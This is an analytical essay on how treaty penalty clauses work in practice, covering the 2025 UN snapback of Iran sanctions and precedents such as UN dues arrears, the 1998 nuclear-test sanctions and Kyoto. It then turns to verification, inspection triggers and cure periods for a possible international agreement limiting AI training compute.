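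Russia tried to pre-empt the E3 by circulating a draft resolution on 24 August that would have extended the deal by six months and barred the Council from considering the matter in the meantime. Other members noticed that the ban would have disabled the snapback for the whole extension. Russia and China removed it on 28 August, the day the E3 sent their notification.

The E3's letter said Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the deal's limit. Several hundred kilograms of it was enriched to up to 60%, compared with the 3.67% the deal allowed and the about 90% needed for weapons. Nobody outside Iran could say where that material was. The letter also cited Iran's thousands of advanced centrifuges and the loss of monitoring.

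| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August | The E3 notify the Council |
| 8 September | South Korea, as Council president, introduces a draft resolution to continue the relief |
| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA sign an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections |
| 19 September | The Council rejects South Korea's draft: 4 in favour, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | The Council rejects a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal to 18 April 2026, by the same count |
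| 28 September | The sanctions return at midnight GMT, according to the E3 |
| 18 October | Resolution 2231 expires and all sanctions end for good, according to Iran, Russia and China |

The UN Secretariat dates the return to 27 September, because midnight GMT was still the evening of the 27th in New York.

Mishra's *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* records that on 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the relief. Guyana and South Korea abstained. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, but their vetoes made no difference because the draft was five votes short of the nine it needed. The snapback clause mattered because it required a vote to continue the relief rather than a vote to reimpose sanctions. The E3's side had exactly nine votes, enough to pass an ordinary sanctions resolution, but Russia and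 China would have vetoed one. The count may also exaggerate the support for sanctions. Everyone knew that three permanent members would block the draft, so a smaller country had little to gain by annoying them.

Russia voted for the draft that day, although it maintained that no snapback procedure was taking place and that even submitting the draft violated Resolution 2231. In *Explanation of Vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia*, Nebenzia said that Russia supported the draft only because it would have kept the relief in place. Ignoring the notification had worked in 2020 because almost the whole Council did so. In 2025, only China and perhaps two or three other members would have joined Russia in doing so.

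The second vote was on a six-month extension proposed by Russia and China. They presented it as a chance for diplomacy, but it required nothing of Iran in return. In the UN summary of the meeting, this was the main complaint even among countries that wanted more talks. Slovenia wanted any extension to have precise conditions, and Sierra Leone said the proposal lacked "concrete and timebound steps". After the vote, the Russian representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

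### What returned by itself and what needed new decisions

The six old resolutions freeze certain Iranian assets abroad, prohibit most arms sales to Iran, and bar it from testing missiles, enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank (FDD 2025). They do not stop anyone from buying Iranian oil, the country's most important export. In the E3's view, all of these rules applied again under international law from the same minute. The Secretariat reissued the list of people and companies subject to the asset freeze on 28 September.

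Governments still had to put the rules into domestic law. Iran Watch (2025), which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, noted that the European Union quickly issued the regulations its members needed. On 29 September the EU also restored its own sanctions, which the UN had never required, including a ban on importing Iranian oil and a freeze on the central bank's assets. Those decisions needed the agreement of all 27 governments, which came within a day or so. The snapback clause could not have compelled that agreement, and any one government could have delayed it.

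The most costly European measures were therefore discretionary. The UN sanctions, which returned automatically, were narrower. The American representative assured the Council that they were aimed at nuclear, missile and arms programmes, not at the wider economy.

### The objections of Iran, Russia and China

Iran, Russia and China maintain that the E3's notification had no legal effect. Polyanskiy (2025) gives the fullest Russian statement of the case in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, which went to the Council before the notification did. Sedehi assessed the main arguments in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris.

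Opponents' best argument against the E3's notification is that the E3 skipped the 35 days of dispute steps that should come before it. The E3 opened a dispute in January 2020 but then suspended it. According to Sedehi, the Joint Commission never met to consider the complaint, and the later stages never took place. On 19 September the British representative answered that a participant only has to notify the Council of an issue it believes is significant non-performance.

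Paragraph 11 of the resolution supports the British answer because it mentions only the notification, while paragraph 37 of the deal supports the other side. The E3 had also made that side's argument themselves when they objected that Iran had not exhausted the dispute procedure before it began to exceed the limits in response to the American withdrawal.

Polyanskiy took the point too far. He argued that the procedure has gaps, such as when the clock starts and which days count, and that the participants had to fix these by consensus before anyone could begin. Iran is a participant, so under this rule it could have blocked every complaint against itself. A narrower objection is harder to dismiss. The E3 had set their complaint aside five years earlier, so it was poor evidence of a good-faith effort to settle the matter in 2025. They could have avoided this objection by filing a new complaint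 in July.

Iran based its charge of bad faith on events around the thirty-day period. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Council that Iran had addressed the E3's concerns about inspections through the Cairo agreement. He said he had also reached an understanding with his French counterpart two days before the second vote, but that the E3 had abandoned this understanding under American pressure. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) added that it was bad faith to punish Iran just after a former participant in the deal had bombed its nuclear sites.

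France replied that it had spent the last eight days looking for a solution and that Iran had refused concrete steps, including disclosing the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. It is hard for outsiders to judge what passed between the two ministers. But an agreement to resume inspections met only part of what the E3 had asked for, and under paragraph 13 the notifying states alone decide whether an issue has been resolved, so a charge of bad faith against them would be difficult to prove.

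Under the "unclean hands" argument, a party that breaks an agreement cannot invoke its remedies. Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal, while European companies, afraid of American penalties, stayed away from the trade Iran had expected. In October 2023 the E3 and the EU also kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift. Araghchi concluded in a July 2025 letter that the E3 had forfeited their status as participants. The E3 said they kept those sanctions because Iran had been breaking the deal since 2019.

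Iran's complaint has some merit, since it did not get what it had bargained for, but it is weaker as a legal defence. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to declare a claim inadmissible because of the accuser's own breach, though it has left open whether the argument could count once a court considers the substance of a case. He thinks the E3 would do better to rely on reciprocity and good faith. The E3 were also in a different position from the United States in 2020, because they had never announced that they were leaving the agreement. And if any shortfall by the accuser were enough to block a penalty, few penalties in a ten-year agreement could be applied. The drafters could have specified how serious an accuser's own breach must be to disqualify it, but they did not.

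The last objection is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that every sanction ended with it. The E3 reply that the sanctions had returned three weeks earlier, and that only the paragraphs suspending them have lapsed. Which side is right depends on whether the notification was valid, which the earlier objections dispute. If it was valid, the expiry no longer applied by 18 October; if it was not, the sanctions relief was never interrupted and the resolution ended on schedule.

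On balance the E3 have the better legal case, mainly because of the wording of paragraph 11, but a careful lawyer could reject it. No court has ruled on the question. UN officials had to take a position, and they treated the sanctions as restored. They reissued the list and updated the sanctions committee's web page. Russia asked the Secretary-General to take the announcement down, arguing that the Secretariat must stay neutral when the Council disagrees. But leaving the old page up would also have meant taking a side, as the United States had found in 2020.

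### A committee that works by consensus

The 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it in 2006, runs the sanctions and includes all fifteen Council members. Its tasks include adding names to the asset-freeze list, granting exemptions and following up violations. The snapback revived the committee and its old working rules, under which the chair circulates a proposal and it passes if no member objects within ten days. Russia and China deny that the committee exists, but either can block any proposal by objecting.

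Russia and China have stopped most of the work of the Security Council's Iran sanctions committee. By June 2026 the committee had not met, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The dispute over the snapback had delayed the Council's choice of committee chairs for the year, so the country holding the Council's monthly presidency filled in as chair. The committee owes the Council a report every ninety days, but Russia and China objected to the American draft in March and the Colombian draft in June. They also seem to have blocked an American update to the sanctions list.

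The Council still met twice to discuss the committee's work, although there was no report to consider. Russia demanded a vote on the agenda both times and lost 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, so the majority could insist on holding the meetings.

The committee received 13 requests to exempt assets from the freeze and objected to none. Russia and China wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee, but these letters did not count as objections, and under the committee's rules a request goes through unless a member objects. The committee can therefore still loosen the freeze case by case, but it cannot extend it to a new company that Iran sets up to replace one on the list.

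The Council created a Panel of Experts in 2010 to investigate violations, with a limited term that had to be renewed regularly. After the snapback, the panel's revived mandate ran to 26 September 2026. The UN's head of political affairs, Rosemary DiCarlo, proposed eight experts, but the committee did not approve them. Appointments need consensus, so the panel had no members for its entire revived term (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The Russian and Chinese vetoes of 17 September 2026 abolished the panel. The committee itself has no fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*), so Russia and China cannot end it in the same way and can only keep it idle.

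Resolution 2231 could have provided that the panel would last as long as the sanctions and that the Secretary-General would appoint its members, though Russia and China might not have agreed to that in 2015.

Several governments have looked for a substitute. In June 2026 Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions for the time being, according to the UN summary of that month's debate. After the September vetoes, France said it would study how to enforce the sanctions. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) mentioned the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea as a possible model. After Russia vetoed the panel for that country in March 2024, a group of governments set up a monitoring team outside the UN. By 1 October 2026 Washington was pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the Iran sanctions, according to Massoud's *US pushes for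 new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

Nobody could veto such a team, and it could publish evidence of violations. But its members would mostly be the governments that accuse Iran, which would give skeptical countries an excuse to ignore its findings. It also could not add names to the UN sanctions list.

The legal positions have not changed. On 1 October the British ambassador told the General Assembly that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every member state, according to Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). The Security Council scheduled another briefing on Iran for 27 October at the request of six members, including Bahrain, France and the United States.

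### Which countries apply the sanctions

A working panel would have compiled a record of which governments comply. Without one, the evidence is scattered, and more of it concerns legal positions than inspections at ports.

The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States apply the sanctions. Japan and Turkey froze the assets of people and companies on the UN list within days of the snapback. The 13 exemption requests are another sign that governments are applying the sanctions, because a government has no reason to ask for the release of money it has not frozen.

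Russia and China say that the restored resolutions do not bind them, and the United States has accused Russia of acting on that view. An editorial by VOA, the American government's broadcaster, alleged that Russia had repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and had supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Both would violate the resolutions. The United States is an interested party, and the panel was meant to investigate claims like these.

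Most countries fall somewhere in between. Somalia, for example, voted against continuing the relief in September 2025 but abstained on the committee and the panel in 2026. In June 2026 eight governments called on all UN members to implement the sanctions fully, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). They included the United Arab Emirates, whose support matters because so much of Iran's trade goes through Dubai. The appeal suggests that the eight thought others were not doing enough. Sedehi expects many states to cite the legal dispute as a reason not to apply the sanctions, and with the committee blocked they would face no consequences at the UN.

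### Whether Iran changed course

For its first years the clause was only a threat, and Iran stayed within the deal's limits until May 2019. Iran was also receiving sanctions relief, or hoping for more, so its compliance cannot be credited to the threat alone. After that the threat failed to keep Iran in the deal, and over six years Iran went far beyond the limits while the E3 left the clause unused. The threat may still have kept Iran from doing something worse, such as leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons, but there is no good way to test that.

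The best evidence of an effect comes from the thirty-day period after the E3's notification in 2025. Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June bombing, but it signed the Cairo agreement twelve days after the notification. RFE/RL reported that on 26 September both Araghchi and the agency said inspectors were back in the country. Iran may have had other reasons to sign, but the timing suggests that the notification influenced its decision.

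Iran did not account for its highly enriched uranium, and it offered what the French representative called "intermediate options" in place of negotiations with Washington. After the second vote, Araghchi repeated the supreme leader's view that talks with the United States were "a pure dead end" because the Americans had attacked during the last ones, according to a UN video record. The bombing had made the E3's demand for talks much harder for Iran to accept, and the 2015 deal had never required Iran to negotiate a new agreement with the United States. A cure period works best when the accused party can escape the penalty by doing what it originally promised, but the E3 were asking for more than that.

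Once the sanctions were back, Iran's cooperation with the IAEA got worse, as its Foreign Ministry had warned on 28 August. On 20 November 2025 the IAEA board demanded that Iran clarify the state of its uranium and its bombed sites (Iran International, 2025), and in response Araghchi declared the Cairo agreement over. FDD (2026) says that Iran let inspectors into several undamaged sites until late 2025 and then stopped, except at the Bushehr power plant, where Russia insists on inspections. On 9 September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). Iran had threatened to leave the NPT if the E3 used the snapback, but a year after they did, it was still a member.

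The snapback did not cause all of this. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites in June 2025, before the E3 gave notice to trigger it. In September 2026 an Iranian spokesman still gave the attacks as the main reason, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*. Israel and the United States began a much larger war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and no change in Iran's nuclear conduct after that date can reasonably be attributed to a UN resolution.

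Visits to undamaged sites ended during the five months between the return of the sanctions and the war, and bomb damage does not explain why. Possible explanations include Iran's anger over the snapback, its fear that inspection reports would help the next attack, and the IAEA board's November resolution. The evidence is not sufficient to separate these causes.

The snapback's economic effect is nearly as hard to isolate, because the United States had already reimposed wide-ranging sanctions in 2018 and returned to a policy of "maximum pressure" in 2025. It also threatens foreign companies with penalties for dealing with Iran, so Asian banks that feared these penalties had probably stopped such business years before. The restored UN sanctions could add most in areas where US pressure is least effective, above all arms and missile technology from Russia and China, but those two governments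 refuse to apply them. The EU's new measures are easier to attribute to the snapback because they followed directly from it, but Europe's trade with Iran had already shrunk after 2018.

In the memorandum of June 2026 the United States promised to end the restored UN sanctions along with its own, so Iran apparently still wanted the UN sanctions lifted. Overall, though, snapback has a poor record. The threat of it probably helped win a limited concession on inspections in the last month before it was carried out, but carrying it out probably helped end that concession. Nothing suggests that snapback brought Iran back within the deal's limits.

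### Where discretion remained

| Point of discretion | 2020 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the breach | The United States alleged one; no body ruled on it | The E3 alleged one and cited IAEA figures; no body ruled on whether Iran's reasons excused it |
| Invoking the clause | The United States chose to, but others denied its right | The E3 waited six years, then chose a date to suit the expiry and Russia's presidency |
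| Stopping it | Thirteen members ignored the notification | The E3 could have accepted an Iranian offer; Russia and China had too few allies to ignore the notification successfully |
| Carrying it out | The Secretariat and nearly all governments did nothing | The Secretariat and the EU acted; Russia and China refused and blocked the committee |
| Restoring the stake | The question did not arise | Only a new resolution can lift the sanctions, and any permanent member can veto it |

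In 2025 the reverse veto kept Russia and China from blocking the sanctions, which most of the Council regarded as in effect. But it worked only because enough governments, and the Secretariat, accepted the notification. That decision comes after a state invokes the clause and before another can stop it, and Resolution 2231 does not specify who makes it.

Governments had the most discretion in carrying out the penalty. Each government that trades with Iran controls a small part of the sanctions relief and could decide for itself whether the relief had ended. Those that reject the notification can keep trading as they please.

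## Defining a breach, proving it and allowing time to cure

A government could trigger the Iran clause if it believed there was "significant non-performance" by Iran, and no independent body had to confirm this. Drafters can choose triggers that depend less on opinion.

| Trigger | Example | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A UN member's unpaid dues reach two years' worth | Which sums count |
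| A public event | A country explodes a nuclear device | Whether it happened, if the country denies it |
| An expert finding | Reviewers find that a country emitted more greenhouse gas than its allowance | The data and the methods |
| A party's belief | A government reports non-performance to the Security Council | Nearly everything |

When anyone can check whether a breach occurred, it should be harder to claim one falsely or to excuse a real one. In practice, the penalty has still depended on whether governments wanted to apply it.

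### Arithmetic: two years of unpaid dues

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly, without anyone having to propose it, once its arrears reach the contributions due from it for the preceding two full years. When reporters asked about American arrears in January 2026, a UN spokesman said that losing the vote was "not a decision of the Secretary-General", according to China Daily (2026).

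The Assembly may still let a member vote if conditions beyond its control prevented payment. ISHR, a human rights group that follows the UN, says São Tomé and Príncipe received this exemption. Some such exception is necessary because the calculation of arrears doesn't account for why a member failed to pay. Iran lost its vote in January 2021 and blamed American banking sanctions for blocking its payment. It recovered the vote that June, after the United States allowed a payment from Iranian money frozen in South Korea.

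The rule failed its first serious test. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for UN peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo, which they considered improper. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that these costs were ordinary expenses of the organisation, and the Assembly accepted the opinion. By late 1964 the Soviet Union owed more than two years' contributions. The United States insisted that the Soviet Union had automatically lost its vote, and Moscow threatened to leave the UN.

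The members avoided the question by hardly voting during the 1964–65 session, passing only what nobody objected to. When Albania forced a vote in February 1965, the United States let it go ahead as a procedural matter. That August the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, gave up the attempt to apply Article 19 and said the United States reserved the same freedom to withhold payments. The sums were never in doubt, but applying the article meant refusing to count a superpower's vote, and most members thought a Soviet walkout would be worse than leaving the debt unpaid.

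The rule works more smoothly against weaker states. Venezuela and eight other countries had lost their votes by February 2026, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026). But the rule does not always make such states pay. Venezuela at one point owed nearly sixteen years of contributions, by ISHR's count.

A published threshold also lets a reluctant payer work out how little it can pay. The United States owed about 3.9 billion dollars in September 2025. In *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, Chen (2025), a former UN official, estimated that it would cross the threshold for 2027 unless it paid roughly a billion dollars, and expected it to lose its vote in 2027 or 2028. In August 2026 the United States began transferring 725 million dollars, less than a fifth of what the UN said it was owed, according to KSL's *US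 plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*.

The money arrived in September, along with 102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesman then said that the United States no longer risked losing its vote in 2027, according to the Thai news report *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (RYT9, 2026). The country still owed 1.3 billion to the regular budget. Washington had not explained the payment when KSL reported it, so Article 19 may not have been the reason, though a debtor trying to keep its vote for the least money would have acted in much the same way.

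Losing the Assembly vote is also a modest penalty for a country with other sources of power. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon, South Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Dues* reported that Gabon lost its Assembly vote while serving on the Security Council but kept its Council vote. The United States would keep its Council veto, which is one reason Chen thought it might accept the loss.

### A public event: the nuclear tests of 1998

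The Glenn Amendment is a US national law, but it takes away benefits that the United States gives other countries. If a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers explodes a nuclear device, the president must impose a fixed list of sanctions. These end most aid and all arms sales, stop government export credits, bar American banks from lending to the offending government and require the United States to oppose World Bank loans to that government.

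India carried out nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998 and announced them itself. President Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May. Pakistan saw this and still tested on 28 and 30 May, evidently because its government feared India more than it feared the sanctions.

The law gave the president no power to waive the penalty on his own, so it came close to following Schelling's advice to leave no room for discretion. But Congress soon changed the law. In July 1998, when American farmers were about to miss a Pakistani wheat tender, it exempted agricultural credits. In October it allowed the president to waive most of the other sanctions for a year, and Clinton started doing so in November, less than six months after the tests. Congress later made the waiver power permanent. President Bush lifted the remaining sanctions over the tests on 22 September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help after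 the attacks of 11 September.

An event is a good trigger only if the offender cannot plausibly deny it. The finding in India's case took two days because India wanted the world to know it had tested. An earlier version of the law was already in force in September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, the kind a nuclear explosion makes. No country claimed it. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a test, though many specialists have since disagreed, and no country lost aid.

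### An expert finding: Kyoto's deduction

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, gave most industrialised countries an allowance of greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Expert teams reviewed each country's figures, and a ten-member enforcement branch ruled on disputed cases. A country that exceeded its allowance would have 1.3 times the excess deducted from its allowance for the next period. For example, a country that had an allowance of 500 million tonnes and emitted 540 million would lose 52 million, which was the 40 million excess plus 12 million that was in effect interest. It would also lose its right to sell allowances.

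Governments had little chance to overrule such a finding. A country could appeal to the full membership only if it had been denied due process, and only a three-quarters majority could override the enforcement branch.

The deduction was a weak penalty because it came from an allowance that the country had not yet received. A country could refuse that allowance, as Japan and Russia did when they declined targets for the second period, although neither was avoiding a penalty. It could also bargain for a second allowance generous enough to make the deduction painless, or leave the agreement. Canada was far over its limit and gave notice in December 2011. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, sixteen days before the period ended. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in and buying the missing allowances would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

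The drafters intended countries to cure excess emissions by buying allowances. Countries had 100 days after the last expert review to cover any excess with allowances or credits from elsewhere, so a country that had missed its target at home could still comply. That window closed in November 2015, almost three years after the last emissions it covered. A delay that climate policy can tolerate would probably be too long for an agreement on AI.

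### What an AI agreement could measure

For AI, the evidence comes from drafts and technical studies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a long halt to the most advanced AI development. Where possible, the draft sets numerical limits. It prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

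Inspectors could check such a limit through compute accounting, a method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors test the entries, for example by rerunning part of the declared work. They then assess whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough for a prohibited run. Inspectors treat these hours much like arrears under Article 19.

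The accounts would have to be fairly exact. Suppose an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40% of its rated speed. A run of 10²⁴ operations then takes nearly 700,000 chip-hours. A centre with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month, so an error of 10% could hide a prohibited run. With 100,000 chips, an error of 1% would be enough to hide one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a small fraction of all computing could fall within the margin of error, especially if inspectors rely on external sensors such as power meters.

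A fixed limit also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes 10²⁴ operations today, a model of the same ability would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years and would escape monitoring. If the number fell by a factor of six each year, this would take about two and a half years. The draft tries to slow the trend by restricting research into better training methods, but research is much harder to track than chips.

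Chip location can also be measured. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Servers in known places could also check a chip's rough position remotely by sending it signals, because a quick reply means that the chip is nearby. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

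None of these measurements can establish whether a model is dangerous. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Tests of dangerous abilities exist, but Scher and Thiergart consider the science behind them immature. Baker and colleagues add that even perfect proof that a model stayed under a limit on operations, or under a certain test score, would not show whether the limit deals with the danger.

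Satellites can show where a radar is but not what it is for, so the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The location rule gave the Americans clear grounds for complaint, but the dispute over the radar's purpose still lasted six years.

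An AI clause can avoid part of that argument by treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach in its own right, an option Baker and colleagues suggest. If guards keep inspectors out of a data centre, the breach is public, and nobody has to judge what the computers inside were doing. Under a similar rule in the MIRI draft, chips at declared sites must stay off while inspectors cannot get enough assurance about their use. A hostile inspector could demand access to military secrets to provoke a refusal, so the agreement would also have to specify what inspectors may ask to see.

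### How small a hidden facility can be

Every trigger discussed so far depends on someone knowing that the chips exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as a facility shrinks. The table combines its findings with the time each facility would need for a run of 10²⁴ operations at the speed assumed above.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What an observer could notice | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
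|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Hard to conceal, though not impossible | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months |

Satellites can find most facilities of about 10,000 chips if nobody deliberately conceals them. One automatic classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. Electricity records also become less useful below about that size. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but a site using a tenth of a megawatt looks like any of several million mid-sized businesses.

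Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records help somewhat. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

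The MIRI draft forbids keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to complete a prohibited training run, so the limit is low enough for its purpose. But satellites can reliably find only facilities hundreds of times larger. Sixteen H100s also have about the same computing power as 48 high-end gaming cards, by the conversion Baker and colleagues use, so strict enforcement could intrude on ordinary computer owners.

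A state could therefore cheat in a small secret facility without setting off any technical trigger, and it would keep its stake. An employee who talks may be the best chance of catching it. The MIRI draft promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which needs no new technology. It is uncertain how well this would work, because a government can staff the facility with a few loyal people.

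### Who has to make the accusation

Once there are signs of a breach, someone usually has to request an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention made such requests very hard to block. Any member may request a challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within twelve hours. The accuser and the accused take no part in the decision. Yet no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, even while members were accusing one another of using chemical weapons.

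Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want a system that can start an inspection without one government accusing another. Their proposal came out of a two-day event at Uppsala University in April 2026, where about sixty specialists and students worked with a database of 33 arms control treaties. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection. For instance, inspectors would go to a site that declared 10,000 chips but drew enough power for 15,000.

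The reason they give is that governments do not invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. They do not count such cases, and governments may also have other reasons for holding back. An accuser may have to reveal how its spies learned of the site, and an inspection that finds nothing is embarrassing. An automatic trigger would help with all of these problems, because no government would be responsible for the request.

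It would still require judgement, though, because somebody has to decide how large an anomaly must be, and the team leaves that calibration to later work. A network that relies on data from the suspect's own power companies can also fail if the suspect stops sending them, so missing data would have to count as an anomaly. Any system sensitive enough to catch small cheats will also produce false alarms, which are tolerable when they lead to an inspection but much less so when they lead to the loss of a stake.

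The MIRI draft instead relies on a council and short deadlines. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If the complaint remains unresolved, the Executive Council can investigate and decide whether there was a violation. Once the council calls for a challenge inspection, the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving in the meantime. Scher and colleagues hope these short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before acting alone.

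The council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft is modeled on the chemical weapons treaty but reverses its default, so that silence or a single objection prevents an inspection. The draft also sets no fixed penalty for a violation. After finding one, the council may require more monitoring, demand that the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions, or do nothing.

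The draft partly makes up for this by giving Washington and Beijing all the monitoring data, so that each can reach its own conclusion. Any member may also take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to air strikes, if there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. The council would review the action but would not have to approve it beforehand. If the council is deadlocked, the treaty's most violent measure depends on one party's belief, the most subjective kind of trigger.

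Baker and colleagues would match the response to the strength of the evidence. They list five steps for ambiguous findings:

1. The inspectors ask for clarification.
2. They investigate the suspicious site or organisation more closely.
3. They use methods that the agreement would not normally allow, such as reading the suspect's code.
4. They demand that some or all of the suspect's computers be off while they investigate.
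5. The other parties impose part of the penalty, or impose it with some probability.

The partial penalty is meant for a state that commits many small violations, each too uncertain to justify the full penalty. It would also lightly punish some innocent states. Whether that is fair depends on how often ambiguous evidence turns out to have an innocent explanation, and nobody has data on this for AI.

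An agreement could combine this ladder with the Uppsala proposal. Anomalies would automatically trigger the first two steps, which would do little harm to an innocent state, and an independent panel would have to confirm a breach before anyone permanently lost a stake. A powerful suspect could still pressure the panel, but inspectors would already have visited the site by then, whereas no challenge inspection has ever taken place under the chemical weapons treaty.

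### Time to put things right

A cure period gives an owner time to correct an honest mistake or catch up if it has fallen behind. A UN member that loses its vote for being in arrears gets it back as soon as it has paid enough, and the Kyoto Protocol gave countries 100 days to buy the emission units they lacked. The period also makes a false alarm less harmful, because the accused state can produce a missing record before it loses anything.

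Some breaches cannot be cured. A debtor can pay late, but India could not undo a nuclear test, and the Glenn Amendment provided no cure period. Completing an AI model is similarly hard to reverse, because a state can promise to delete the model weights but inspectors have no reliable way to confirm that it has deleted every copy. Cure periods suit failures that a state can correct, such as a late declaration, a broken camera or an unexplained gap in the register.

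These periods can also give an offender time to finish a prohibited training run. In the thirty days that the Iran clause allowed, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI draft's limit. The same site could complete a prohibited run in about three days, less than the five days the draft allows for an explanation.

Ideally, the cure period gives an honest owner enough time to fix the problem but ends before a dishonest one can profit from it. This is easy for unpaid dues, since a few more months of debt do little damage. It may be impossible for unexplained work on 10,000 chips, because an honest operator might need a week to reconstruct its records, while a dishonest one would need only three days to complete the run.

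An agreement can stop the work immediately and still allow a cure period before the owner forfeits its stake. The suspicious computers would shut down within hours, and the owner would then have a week or a month to explain itself before losing anything permanently. At two dollars per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use, 10,000 idle chips cost about 480,000 dollars a day. The agreement should say who bears that cost if the owner turns out to be innocent, because otherwise the other parties could use pauses to harass a competitor. This method also needs inspectors who can confirm that the machines are off, so it cannot help with a site that nobody has found.

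An owner might also breach, cure and breach again. The United States can do something like this under Article 19 by paying just enough each time it nears the limit. An AI agreement could add up the days of breach over, say, two years, so that each new violation leaves less time to cure.

Any fixed number of days will soon be out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI abilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, whereas the procedures of the chemical weapons treaty have stayed largely the same since 1997. If the threefold yearly trend continues, a run that takes three days now would take one day next year and under three hours in three years, which is the interval between review conferences in the MIRI draft. The draft's technical body can adjust definitions and methods sooner, subject to the council's veto. A formula would be safer than a fixed number of days. For example,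 the drafters could allow unexplained work to continue for at most a tenth of the time the site would need for a prohibited run, and have the technical body update that estimate every few months. The limit for 10,000 H100s would now be about seven hours.

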